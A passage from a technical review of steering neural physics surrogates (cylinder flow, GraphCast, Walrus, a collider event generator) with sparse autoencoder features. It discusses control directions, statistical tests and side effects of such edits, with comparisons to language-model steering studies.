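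The correlations suggest that the SAE edit did more than damp the flow. Multiplying a zero-mean field by a constant doesn't change its correlation with the target, but the SAE edit raised the correlation from 0.338 to 0.468. With a correlation of 0.468 and an nRMSE of 0.993, the formula gives an amplitude of about 0.92, so there would have been little damping overall. This is good evidence that the pattern changed if the scored fields had no steady part. If they had one, damping the oscillation would also raise the correlation, because the shared steady flow would make up more of the forecast.

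None of the four scores measures timing directly. One could also report, for a few points in the wake, how many frames the velocity peaks moved and how much their height changed. Subich and colleagues replace squared error with a loss that separates similar quantities, with one term for amplitude and another for lack of correlation. Retraining GraphCast with this loss improved the finest scale it could resolve from 1,250 to 160 kilometres. For the cylinder, separate scores for amplitude and phase would show whether the SAE edit had moved the vortices or blurred them.

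### Static edits on an oscillation

A single constant cannot move the peak of a single oscillating feature. If its activation is z(t) = z̄ + A cos(ft), the three static edits give:

- scaling by k: kz̄ + kA cos(ft);
- adding c: z̄ + c + A cos(ft);
- clamping at c: c.

The first two peak at the same moments as before, and the third has no peaks. Hu and colleagues conclude that the usual ways of steering language models do not work for a flow that changes over time, and that an edit has to follow the cycle. The algebra supports this for one feature at a time.

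Static edits are less limited when there are several features. Suppose that two features contribute cos(ft) and sin(ft) to the velocity at the same node. Their sum peaks an eighth of a cycle after the cosine does, so scaling the sine feature to zero makes the peak an eighth of a cycle, or three frames, earlier. It also weakens the oscillation by about 30%, and the same edit may delay the peak at a node where the features contribute differently. Static scaling could therefore have shifted the phase somewhat, but it is a poor tool for this task.

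The reported −118.6% is weak evidence of how well scaling can work. A scaling factor of 1 leaves the activations unchanged and scores 0%, so a procedure that tuned the factors to the reported metric could not have ended at −118.6%. The loss that Hu and colleagues use for rotation would not favour such a result either, because its largest data term is the same squared error and its penalty on changes to the embedding is zero at a factor of 1. They say they optimised the factors but do not give the loss, starting point or number of steps.

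Rotation changes only a feature's variation around its average, μ(n). Scaling also multiplies the average, which alters the steady flow that was already correct. A stronger baseline would scale only the variation, which is the damping edit from the previous calculation. If the ten features carried most of the oscillation, this baseline might beat the rotation on the reported metric.

The additive score of exactly 0.0% suggests that the optimiser found no useful constant and stayed near zero. Hu and colleagues instead write that the SAE's decoder absorbs the constant into its bias, the fixed vector that it adds to every embedding. But adding c to a feature moves every embedding by c times the feature's direction, as changing the bias by that amount would, so the shift still reaches the surrogate's decoder. Even with a constant of zero, the forecast passes through the SAE, so the score also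 indicates that the SAE's reconstruction error barely degrades the forecast here.

Most of the error that clamping added was outside the wake. By the reported figures, the added error equalled 494.1% of the whole gap, and at most 149.6% of the gap can have come from the wake region, so about 70% or more of the added error was elsewhere. We would expect this if Hu and colleagues set each feature to the same constant at every node, including the many nodes where it is normally zero. Clamping each selected feature to its own time average at each node would avoid this, because it would remove the feature's oscillation and leave the steady flow mostly intact. By the damping calculation, this method could have a positive score.

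### Comparing the dictionary with PCA

The comparison between SAE features and principal components is stronger than the comparison with static edits, because it uses the same rotation, loss and optimiser for both representations. Hu and colleagues tried five numbers of pairs, from four to eight, and three weights for the penalty on changes to the embedding. The 15 SAE settings closed between 21.3% and 26.1% of the gap, so even the worst did better than the best PCA setting, which closed 16.0%. They chose the best setting for each representation on the same test flow they used for the final score, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic but cannot explain the ranking on that flow.

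It remains unclear whether the advantage comes from what the SAE learned. Hu and colleagues attribute it to the SAE isolating the shedding, which they say PCA mixes with unrelated physics. But the SAE's 1,024 features also form 523,776 possible pairs, about 64 times as many as the 8,128 from PCA's 128 components. The procedure keeps only the pairs that look most like a sine and a cosine, and the best of half a million pairs will usually look better than the best of eight thousand. A frozen random dictionary, the control that Benson and colleagues used on satellite embeddings, would offer as many pairs without the learning if it had 1,024 directions.

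The way the procedure selects pairs may also favour the SAE, because it averages each feature over the whole mesh before measuring its oscillation. Consider a wave cos(qx − ft) travelling downstream past evenly spaced nodes. If a feature covers a stretch of n wavelengths, the average still oscillates, but with an amplitude of

|sin(πn)/(πn)|

When averaged over space, a feature confined to a quarter of a wavelength keeps 90% of its amplitude. A feature that covers a whole wavelength keeps none, because its peaks and troughs cancel, and one that covers two and a half wavelengths keeps 13%. Sparse features tend to be local, while a principal component has non-zero scores almost everywhere. The principal components that carry most of the vortex street may therefore appear to oscillate very little. If so, the filter would discard them, and the rotation would act only on minor components. Hu and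 colleagues do not report how much of the oscillation the selected pairs carry in each representation, which would show whether this happened.

PCA could avoid the problem with a different decomposition. Instead of finding directions among the 128 numbers at a single node, one could treat the embeddings of all nodes in a frame as one long vector H and decompose the sequence of frames. A wake with a single frequency then has the form

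H(t) = B + P cos(ft) + Q sin(ft)

where B, P and Q are fixed vectors. Two components capture all of the variation, and an eight-frame advance is a single rotation in their plane once one has matched their amplitudes. Harmonics at twice the frequency need a second pair and twice the angle. In a regularly repeating flow, this would close nearly the whole gap without any dictionary, so the PCA score of 16.0% describes one way of using PCA rather than a limit of dense directions.

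Hu and colleagues also point to where the corrections occur. With SAE features, some nodes in the core of the wake improved by more than 40%, and the improvement covered more of the wake than with PCA. But the experiment's design partly determines this location. The flow upstream of the cylinder is steady, so shifting it in time creates no difference to correct. The rotation preserves the time average, so it acts only where a feature oscillates. Because the edit enters just before the node-by-node decoder, changing one node also cannot directly affect another. With all three representations, the improvement was concentrated behind the cylinder.

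One example pair also complicates the explanation that the SAE isolates single mechanisms. Its first feature is strongest just behind the cylinder, and its second is strongest further downstream. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the dictionary separates local structures, although their ranking favours pairs that overlap. If both features belong to a single shedding cycle, the dictionary has split one mechanism by location, and the rotation recombines the two parts.

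### A target taken from the same forecast

Hu and colleagues made the target by shifting the surrogate's own forecast by eight frames. The test is controlled because the surrogate can certainly produce the target, so any remaining error must come from the edit. Using this target also means they did not correct a real case of phase drift. The experiment contains no measured lag between the surrogate and COMSOL, the solver it imitates. If the original timing was right, even a perfect score would not have brought the forecast closer to COMSOL.

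The steered forecast at frame t should equal the original forecast at frame t + 8, so one can reach this target without editing the network, by running the rollout for eight more steps and relabelling the frames. This closes 100% of the gap and takes less than a fifth of a second at the GPU speed that Pfaff and colleagues report. It also works for a growing lag if the relabelling varies over time. An edit inside the network would have an advantage where relabelling fails, for example when the inlet speed changes at a known moment. Relabelling would shift the response to that change along with the vortices, whereas the ideal edit would shift only the vortices. Testing the method on such a flow would show whether it offers anything that relabelling does not.

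The tuning also had more information than an operator would have. Hu and colleagues fitted the angles to the target at every node in all 121 frames. They present the study as a proof of concept, limited to one wake regime and one shift, and list tuning from a few live sensors as future work. They add that their method of finding pairs suits flows with one dominant frequency, and that steering cannot supply physics the surrogate never learned.

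The procedure, as described, edits a stored sequence of embeddings and decodes each frame without feeding the steered velocities back into the surrogate. The paper's explanations of the static edits refer to the surrogate's rollout, however, so this is not entirely clear. The difference matters because a regularly shedding wake has no preferred starting time. If an edit really moved the vortices forward by eight frames, and the surrogate took the result as its next input, the vortices should stay eight frames early after the editing stops. One could test this by editing a few frames, letting the surrogate continue alone for several cycles, and measuring the timing again. If the vortices returned to their original timing or lost their shape, the edited frames would have looked like a shifted wake, but the surrogate could not have continued that wake from them.

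## Control directions that a steering effect must beat

Hu and colleagues rotated sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which closed 26.1% of the gap between their forecast and a time-shifted target. To interpret this number, we need to know how much of the gap the same procedure would close with directions that represent nothing in particular. Researchers can measure this by steering such directions, called control directions, in the same way as the feature.

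At least five things besides the supposed mechanism can produce a steering effect, and each needs a different control:

| Possible source of the effect | Control |
|---|---|
| Size of the push | Random directions, pushed equally hard at every node |
| Geometry of the data | Random directions with the embeddings' covariance; top principal components |
| The dictionary in general | Other features that are equally active at the same nodes |
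| Selection and tuning | The same search among control directions; new trajectories for the final score |
| The metric | Edits made directly to the finished forecast |

### Equal pushes

A large enough push in almost any direction will change a forecast. When MacMillan and Ouellette scale a feature, they move the embedding at each node by γzₖdₖ, where dₖ has length 1. The matching control keeps the amount and changes only the direction:

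h′ = h + γzₖr

Here r is a random unit vector. The control edit is the same size as the feature edit at every node. Adding the same multiple of r everywhere would be a poor control, because it would change nodes over calm sea that the feature edit leaves alone.

If activations are rescaled after steering, a steering push and a control push of equal size can change the activation by different amounts. Suppose an activation in Walrus has length 10, and that steering restores this length afterwards, as in Fear and colleagues' method. A push of 10 at right angles to the activation moves it by about 7.7 after rescaling, while a push of 10 along the activation leaves it unchanged because rescaling undoes the push. The control should therefore match the steering edit in the distance between the original activation h and the rescaled activation h′.

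Comparing several sizes of push also helps. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pushed activations in a small language model and measured how much its next-word prediction changed. The change typically stayed nearly flat for small pushes, then rose more or less steadily. If a feature's effect starts rising at a slightly smaller push than a random direction's does, a test at one well-chosen size could make the difference look very large.

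### Directions that follow the data

The usual random direction is isotropic, meaning that it is equally likely to point anywhere. This makes it a weak control when the embeddings vary along only a few directions. Suppose that embeddings of 128 numbers have a variance of 24 along each of four directions, and that the other 124 directions share a total variance of 4. Suppose also that the forecast responds equally to all four directions and ignores the rest. Pushes of length 1 then have these effects:

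| Direction of the push | Average share of squared length in the four directions | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| A feature that lies within the four | 100% | 1 |
| Isotropic random direction | 3% | 0.18 |
| Random direction with the embeddings' covariance | 93% | 0.97 |
| Top principal component | 100% | 1 |

The isotropic direction has 4/128 of its squared length in the four directions on average, and the square root of 4/128 is about 0.18. The feature beats it by a factor of nearly six. Any direction in the span of those four would do as well, so the factor is not evidence of what the feature represents.

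Earlier work had shown that SAE directions change a model's output more than isotropic random directions do, which suggested that SAEs had found directions the model uses. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison in GPT-2 on about two million tokens and added a second control, the difference between two random vectors drawn with the mean and covariance of real activations. SAE features still had a larger effect than the isotropic directions in every case. Compared with the covariance-matched control, their effect was larger or smaller depending on the type of SAE and how sparse it was, and sparser SAEs had more influential features.

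Researchers had called SAE reconstruction errors pathological because replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed GPT-2's output far more than moving it an equal distance in an isotropic direction. Compared with the covariance-matched directions of the new control, the errors generally had unremarkable effects, although the result varied from layer to layer.

For a surrogate, one can draw such a direction by multiplying a vector g of independent standard normal numbers by the square root of the embeddings' covariance matrix Σ:

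r = Σ^½g / ‖Σ^½g‖

A simpler method is to subtract one recorded embedding from another and scale the result to length 1. In GPT-2, the two methods had almost the same effects. Neither embedding should be the one being edited, because Lee and Heimersheim showed that pushing the current activation towards another one partly erases the current activation, which has a large effect of its own.

In the cylinder flow, the covariance of embeddings over the whole mesh mostly reflects differences between walls, inlet, wake and open water. A stricter control would compute the covariance only from nodes where the feature is active, because this captures how embeddings normally vary where the edit is made.

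Covariance-matched directions are mixtures of real features, each at reduced strength, so a feature may still be important in the surrogate even if steering with it produces no larger a total change in the forecast than steering with them. The comparison is more informative for a specific change, such as a lower central pressure in one storm, because a random mixture should produce that change only occasionally.

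### Other features from the same dictionary

Steering a feature may have a larger effect than steering along any random direction just because the feature came from a trained dictionary. Steering other features from the same dictionary can test whether the effect is specific to this one.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared selected features with matched controls in the language model Gemma-2-2B. For four tasks and three types of SAE, they selected features that were active on nearly every example and removed them all at once. They then removed 20 control sets of the same size, matched on how often and how strongly the features are active. In one task, the prompt defines arbitrary labels for sets of words and the model has to apply them. Removing the nine features selected from one SAE cut accuracy on this task from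 100% to 18.4%, while removing the control sets left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected features did more damage than removing the average control set in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type.

If the edit affects only part of the map, control features need to match the steered feature's activity in that part, not just overall. Gu and Last's control features, for example, matched their convection feature overall but were almost inactive inside the storms. The controls for a wake feature should be active in the wake, with similar values of zₖ at the same nodes. Decoder norms also have to match, because the size of the push is the activation times the length of the direction. In the cylinder and GraphCast dictionaries, every direction has length 1, so the norms already match.

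Controls drawn from the same dictionary can also be too strict. If the dictionary has split cyclones into several regional features, a control may be another of these features, and a real cyclone feature will then look unspecific. Researchers should therefore report how similar each control is to the tested feature, both in direction and in where it is active.

### Equal searches

Researchers usually rank thousands of candidate features, try several steering strengths, and report the best result. Suppose the measured effects of useless directions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected effect is then 0 for a single random direction, about 2.5 for the best of 100, and about 3.6 for the best of 4,096, the size of the GraphCast dictionary.

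Testing on new trajectories removes the part of this advantage that comes from luck in the measurements. A feature that looked good only because of noise in the first five storms will do worse on the next five. But some directions steer better than others without representing anything in particular, and the best of 4,096 random directions will still steer well on new storms. To remove this second advantage, the control directions need the same search as the features, with the same number of candidates, ranking rule, choice of sign and strength, and number of optimisation steps.

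The number of features steered together is also part of the search. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding more of the top-ranked features did not steadily improve steering in language models with any of the methods tested, because features with little or negative effect eventually outweigh the useful ones. If researchers tune this number for the SAE, they should also tune it for the controls.

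### Edits to the finished forecast

Editing a finished forecast may improve a metric without any access to the network. For example, multiplying the dip in surface pressure around the centre of a GraphCast hurricane by 1.2 makes the hurricane deeper. If the metric is central pressure alone, this edit will score as well as a steered feature. Relabelling the frames of the cylinder forecast and correcting the average pressure bias in Gu and Last's storms are edits of the same kind.

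If steering scores the same as such an edit, the metric is too easy. The rescaled hurricane has lower pressure but unchanged winds, so a score that includes the winds could distinguish it from a steered storm whose pressure and winds changed together.

### A direction that is normally silent

None of these controls detects a direction that can change the output but plays no part in ordinary forecasts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how such a direction can mislead activation patching, in which researchers store an internal activation from a model's run on one input and insert it into a run on another. They can also replace only the activation's component along a single direction and leave the rest unchanged.

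Here is a made-up surrogate whose embedding has three numbers, a, b and c. Its forecast of vortex strength is 2b + c. The vortex information that the forecast uses is in c. Whether a vortex is present can also be read from a, but a does not affect the forecast. Changing b would change the forecast, but b is always 0.

| Run | a | b | c | Forecast strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
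| Vortex | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Calm, with a from the vortex run | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calm, with b from the vortex run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calm, with c from the vortex run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Calm, patched along the sum of a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The last row uses the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The vortex run has a component of 0.71 along v because a is 1, and the calm run has none. Patching therefore adds 0.71v = (0.5, 0.5, 0) to the calm run, which switches on b and produces a full vortex. An experimenter would conclude that v is the vortex mechanism, although c, which determines the forecast in every normal run, never changed. Removing v from the vortex run gives (0.5, −0.5, 1) and a forecast of 0, so the vortex disappears and this test doesn't expose the error either.

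However, a direction can contain a part that the output ignores without being illusory. The sum of a and c also contains a, but patching along it transfers the vortex through c, the real signal. Removing a, which the output ignores, and patching again distinguishes this sum from the sum of a and b. Patching along c alone still transfers the vortex, while patching along b alone does nothing because both runs have the same value of b.

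This check is straightforward in the cylinder surrogate. Hu and colleagues edit the embedding just before the node-by-node decoder, which turns 128 numbers into a change in two velocity components. For a small push δ, the change in output is Jδ, where J is a matrix with two rows and 128 columns, so at least 126 of the 128 dimensions have no immediate effect at any one node. One can compute which part of a feature's direction the decoder responds to. If the embeddings never vary along that part in unedited forecasts, steering has switched on something the surrogate does not normally use.

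Covariance-matched controls make this error worse. The number b has no variance, so covariance-matched directions contain none of it, and b will look exceptional compared with them. An SAE is unlikely to learn b, because reconstructing the embeddings never requires it. But researchers could easily find b by optimising an edit for its effect on the output.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, treat the subspace illusion as part of a wider problem. Large networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same output, so different interventions can support incompatible explanations of one behaviour. They recommend more varied and more targeted interventions, which can distinguish between explanations that a single kind of edit cannot.

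### Results from language models

Researchers have compared SAE steering with simpler methods far more often in language models than in surrogates. In the best-known comparison, *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), simple baselines steered better than SAE features. A language model gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the intended concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

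Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, report a similar gap on nine goals, such as making the text angry or about weddings. They scaled all steering vectors to the same length before applying them, and multiplied a score for the intended behaviour by one for coherence:

| Steering vector | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
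|---|---|---|
| One SAE feature | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Difference of means | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Several SAE features, combined and optimised | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The difference of means subtracts one group's average activation from another's, as in Fear and colleagues' work on Walrus. This direction beat the single feature on seven of nine goals in the smaller model, but on only four of nine in the larger one. The combined vector shows that a dictionary can help build a good steering direction even when its individual features steer poorly. But Soo and colleagues tuned the number of features to combine, a setting the difference of means doesn't have, so the two methods were not tuned equally.

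Much of the loss seems to come from choosing the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad and colleagues (2025) distinguish features that mainly capture patterns in the input from features with an understandable effect on the output, and they choose steering features by that effect. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut AxBench. When they selected and labelled features with supervision, SAEs came close to AxBench's LoRA reference, which trains a small addition to the model's weights. Both results suggest that the dictionaries contain good steering features. Jørgensen and Hansen also report that features selected with only the interpretability-based parts of their method were surprisingly good at causing what their labels describe.

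In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more interpretable SAEs steer better, using 90 SAEs for three language models. They measured interpretability by asking a language model to describe each feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. The rank correlation between interpretability and the AxBench steering score was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and absent or uncertain among the least sparse.

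Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This raised steering scores by 52.5% on average compared with Arad and colleagues' selection method, and the correlation between steering scores and interpretability fell to about zero. The correlation may have fallen because every SAE contains a few features that steer strongly, so selecting them leaves little variation between SAEs for interpretability to predict.

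A feature with a strong steering effect may still change the output differently from one text to the next. Hoang and colleagues removed each feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the scores of all possible next words. Of the 10,632 features that they had selected for their link to a city's country and that were active in enough contexts to analyse, only 25 pushed the output in one consistent direction. Features that help the model copy a word or apply a rule had mostly diffuse effects, which makes sense because the word to copy changes each time.

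For weather, the same measurement requires first centring each map of a feature's effect on its storm. Otherwise, a feature that deepens every cyclone by 5 hPa would seem to have unrelated effects in the Atlantic and the Pacific, because it would change different parts of the map. The effects could vary as much in GraphCast as in a language model, because eight more rounds of message passing follow the edit. There is less room for variation in the cylinder surrogate, where only the decoder follows the edit.

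The numbers do not transfer, because a forecast has no fluency score and AxBench has no solver to check against. The lesson about selecting features should transfer, because it depends only on the difference between what activates a feature and what the feature changes. It is also easier to apply in a surrogate, because the output is a set of physical quantities. Researchers can rank features by their effect on vortex timing or central pressure without asking another model to judge.

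### Moving the Z boson

Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually broad set of controls in *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, a study of ShellFlow, a network trained on about 825 million recorded events from the Large Hadron Collider. ShellFlow generates the energies and directions of the particles in an event. For a generated pair of muons, one can calculate the mass of a particle that would have decayed into them. A histogram of these masses has a peak near 91 GeV from the Z boson and peaks at lower masses from other particles.

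Urquía-Calderón and colleagues looked for a direction that would move the Z peak and nothing else. They did not use an SAE. They calculated how the mass of each muon pair responds to small changes in the activations, and chose the direction ξ that maximises

ξᵀΣ_Zξ / ξᵀ(Σ_Z + Σ_rest)ξ

where ξᵀΣ_Zξ is the average squared alignment between ξ and the gradients of pairs near the Z, and Σ_rest does the same for all other pairs. Adding a multiple α of this vector, with α from −3 to 3, moved the fitted peak between 62 and 131 GeV. They compared the Z vector with these controls:

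| Control | Result for the control | Result for the Z vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length, α up to ±2 | Peak stays at 89–92 GeV | Peak moves to about 70 or 115 GeV |
| Removing random directions | Peak 1–4% broader | Peak about 18% broader |
| Difference of means, scaled to move the Z as far | Counts below 60 GeV change by 36% on average | 11% |
| Fisher vector, scaled to move the Z as far | Counts below 60 GeV change by 72% on average | 11% |
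| Same recipe for a range of masses with no peak | Steering about half as strong; removal changes nothing | Removal broadens the peak |

The Fisher vector separates the average gradients of the two groups while keeping the spread within each group small. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues compared the side effects of this vector and the difference of means after matching the size of their effects rather than the size of the push. This comparison suits an engineer who needs a given shift and wants to know which vector does less damage elsewhere.

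The range without a peak is a particularly useful control because it tests the method used to build the vector. A vector built for masses of 30 to 37 GeV, where there is no particle, still steers about half as strongly as the Z vector. Much of the steering effect therefore comes from following gradients rather than from anything special about the Z. The removal test is better evidence that ShellFlow uses the Z direction to form the peak, but the peak survives without it, so the direction is only partly responsible.

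The random vectors were an easy control because ShellFlow generates each event in 200 steps and the control used a new random vector at every step, so its effects largely cancelled. At a single step, the cosine between the Z vector and the average gradient is about 0.15, while a random direction in 256 dimensions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.06. If the gradient kept its size and direction throughout, one random vector held fixed for all 200 steps would typically move the peak about 40% as far as the Z vector does.

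The gradients also predicted that the peak would shift by 0.122 in the logarithm of the mass per unit of α, and steering shifted it by 0.1255. But the same formula was nearly as accurate for the difference of means, so the agreement shows that ShellFlow responds almost linearly to these pushes, whatever they represent.

Urquía-Calderón and colleagues also mention the trivial edit of multiplying every muon's energy in the finished events by the same factor. This moves the Z peak, but also the rest of the spectrum. A fairer output edit would rescale only muon pairs whose mass is already near 91 GeV. That edit would be selective by construction, so selectivity alone cannot show that a steering vector corresponds to ShellFlow's representation of the Z.

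### A p-value from control directions

With enough control directions, one can calculate how unusual the feature's effect is. Méloux and colleagues recommend a standard test for claims about the inside of a network. Their title refers to a study from 2009 in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found responses to human emotion. The test compares the observed score T with scores T₁ to T_B from B cases in which the supposed mechanism is absent:

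p = (1 + number of T_b that are at least T)/(B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues use randomised networks for these cases. A steering test can instead keep the trained surrogate and compare the feature with control directions. Suppose steering along a feature deepens held-out storms by 8 hPa on average, and three of 99 covariance-matched directions deepen them by at least as much. Then p = (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the feature itself, so p cannot be zero. With 20 controls, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048.

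The test is valid only if a feature no better than a random direction would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Searching more widely for the feature than for the controls breaks this condition. If the feature is the best of 20 candidates and each control is a single draw, a useless feature will land in the top 5% about 64% of the time. Each control should then also be the best of 20 random directions. Testing every feature in the dictionary requires many more controls. To keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5% for 4,096 features, the simplest correction requires p-values of at most about 0.000012, which takes at least 81,919 control directions.

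A p-value must also come from the right comparison. Hoang and colleagues report values below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for removing their selected features, but these test only whether accuracy fell at all, and removing the control features also lowered accuracy significantly. The relevant test compares the selected features with the controls. With 20 controls, its rank-based p-value cannot be below 0.048, however large the difference. In their weakest case, accuracy fell to 95.7% when the selected features were removed and to 98.3% for the controls, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points across the controls. Removing the selected features did more damage than removing any of the 20 control sets, but the difference was small.

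The number of flows tested matters as well as the number of control directions. Testing a thousand control directions on one cylinder flow can show that a feature is unusual for that flow, but not that it would be unusual for a cylinder of another size. The confidence interval for the feature's advantage over the controls should therefore be computed by resampling held-out simulations or, for GraphCast, storms.

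## Whether steering one feature disturbs other mechanisms

Steering a feature can change the intended target more than steering along any control direction does, and still have unwanted effects elsewhere. Suppose that turning up a hurricane feature deepens the storm by 8 hPa, far more than any matched control does, but also warms the air over Siberia. A comparison based on central pressure would miss the warming, and an operator who only wanted to correct the hurricane would also introduce a temperature error.

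An edit can reach other parts of a forecast by three routes. The edited direction may overlap with directions that the surrogate uses for something else. The surrogate may pass the change from place to place within the same step. In a rollout, the changed prediction also becomes the next input, so the change can spread further at every step. The point at which researchers edit the network determines which routes are open:

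| Surrogate | Point of the edit | Overlapping directions | Spread between places within a step | Feedback over the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder flow | After the last message-passing round | Yes | No | Apparently not |
| GraphCast | At the eighth of 16 rounds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Walrus | After the last processing block | Yes | Only through the decoder | Yes |

### Overlapping directions

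Suppose we push an embedding by an amount δ along the direction dₖ of one feature, and we read another feature j by projecting the embedding onto its direction dⱼ. The readout of feature j then changes by

δ(dⱼ·dₖ)

Both directions have length 1, so the product dⱼ·dₖ is the cosine of the angle between them. Principal components are at right angles to each other, so pushing one leaves the scores of all the others unchanged. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with more directions than dimensions cannot have this property. By a result known as the Welch bound, any m directions in n dimensions must include a pair whose cosine has an absolute value of at least

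√((m − n)/(n(m − 1)))

The largest absolute cosine between two feature directions must be at least 0.083 in the cylinder dictionary, which has 1,024 directions in 128 dimensions, and at least 0.041 in the GraphCast dictionary, which has 4,096 in 512. The root-mean-square cosine over all pairs obeys the same bound, so the overlap is not confined to one pair. Random directions in 128 dimensions have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.088, so training can hardly reduce the overlap by this measure.

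Such an overlap may have no effect when the push is small, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that a wall feature has a cosine of 0.083 with the vortex feature, that its input before the ReLU is −0.5 at some node, and that the encoder reads each feature along its dictionary direction. Pushing the vortex feature by 5 raises the wall feature's input to about −0.09, so the wall feature stays off. Pushing it by 10 raises the input to 0.33, and the wall feature turns on. A side effect that is absent at one strength can therefore appear at twice that strength. The surrogate's own layers can have similar thresholds.

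### Spread through space and time

GraphCast's long mesh edges mean that a change near one hurricane can affect very distant weather within a single six-hour step. Sound travels about 7,000 kilometres in six hours, so any change beyond that distance within one step is an artefact.

Small side effects can grow or die out over a rollout. Suppose an edit adds 0.001 degrees to the temperature of a distant place at each of the 40 steps of a ten-day forecast. The total reaches 0.34 degrees if the surrogate amplifies temperature differences by 9% per step, but stays near 0.01 degrees if it shrinks them by 9% per step. A measured side effect therefore means little unless researchers say how far into the forecast they measured it.

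Some of this spread is correct, because a deeper hurricane would alter the weather around it in the following days. Measuring the side effects both after one step and at the end of the run helps separate the edit's direct effects from those that develop in later steps.

### Fat-handed interventions

Side effects also weaken the evidence that the surrogate uses a feature. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that X causes Y if one could change Y by intervening on X, provided the intervention affects Y only through X. Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it also changes other causes of Y. If steering a convection feature in GraphCast also raises the moisture the model represents, and the storm deepens, we can't tell from the experiment which change deepened it.

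Woodward also distinguishes causes by how specific they are. A radio's tuning dial is specific because each position selects a different station, while the on-off switch only determines whether there is any sound. A steering direction is like the dial if the sign and size of the push along it set the strength of a vortex. It is like the switch if any push, positive or negative, sets off the same instability, and in that case the direction need not represent vortices.

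Some changes necessarily occur together. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argue that intervening on a whole always changes some of its parts too, so such interventions are always fat-handed. Strengthening a vortex necessarily lowers the pressure in its core, so the lower pressure should not count as a side effect.

### Concept directions in Walrus

In the Walrus experiments, Fear and colleagues tested steering more broadly than usual, steering several physical systems and examining more than one field. They took their vortex direction from simulations of shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other. They list 18 simulations with vortices and 10 with laminar (smooth) flow.

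They standardised the activations at each position to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then subtracted the laminar group's average from the vortex group's. The result, Δ, has a separate vector for each place and time step, so it contains the typical locations of the vortices as well as any other differences between the groups. A second version averages Δ over all positions to give a single vector.

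The printed formula for adding the direction to an activation a is

a′ = a + α‖a‖²Δ/‖Δ‖²

after which Fear and colleagues rescale a′ to the length of a. The squares have an odd consequence, because the push has length α‖a‖²/‖Δ‖ and so doubling Δ halves it. With ‖a‖ = 10, ‖Δ‖ = 2 and α = 0.3, the push has length 15, compared with 3 if neither length were squared. The squares may be a misprint. If they are not, the same α can mean very different pushes for different directions.

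Subtracting the vortex direction from a flow with two large vortices weakened them more and more as α rose from 0.3 to 1, until the flow was smooth. Fear and colleagues point out that this could happen even if Walrus had no representation of vortices. Walrus predicts how the flow changes from one step to the next, so a subtraction that only shrank these changes would leave the flow in its smooth initial state.

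They therefore also added the direction to a laminar flow. Values of α up to about 0.4 produced slight rotation, and values from 0.4 to 0.5 produced well-formed vortices. This rules out the explanation that steering only freezes the flow. However, their example flow has the same Reynolds number and dye properties as a simulation in the vortex group. Several trajectories share each parameter setting, so this one may well have been laminar, but flows with these parameters can evidently form vortices without steering.

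Fear and colleagues made two more directions in the same way. For diffusion, they compared flows whose dye spreads quickly with flows whose dye spreads slowly. Adding this direction blurred the edges of the dye, and subtracting it sharpened them. For speed, they compared identical simulations sampled at different time intervals. Adding this direction made a vortex form earlier, and subtracting it delayed the vortex.

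They then applied the vortex and speed directions from shear flow to three other systems, with α = 0.1 and −0.1:

| System | Direction | Positive push | Negative push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid heated from below | Vortex, averaged over positions | Convection earlier and larger | Less convection |
| Fluid heated from below | Vortex, spatial structure kept | More convection | More convection |
| Two gases with shock fronts | Vortex, averaged | More and larger rotating features | Fewer and smaller ones |
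| Two gases with shock fronts | Speed, averaged | Shocks move faster | Shocks move more slowly |
| Reacting chemicals | Vortex, averaged | Moving spots become spirals | Not described |

In the gases, the new rotation appeared especially along the shock fronts, where one would expect real vortices to form. Fear and colleagues conclude that Walrus may represent rotation in a way that is not specific to one kind of physics.

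### Warning signs in the steered flows

When both signs of a push increase convection, the direction is behaving like a switch. Let E(α) be the change in convection that a push of α causes. We can split it into a part that reverses with the sign of the push and a part that does not:

reversing part = (E(α) − E(−α))/2

non-reversing part = (E(α) + E(−α))/2

With the spatial structure kept, the non-reversing part was larger than the reversing part. We would expect this from a generic disturbance, since almost any irregularity will make a layer of fluid overturn when it is heated strongly from below. With the averaged direction, the reversing part was larger, which is better evidence for a vortex direction.

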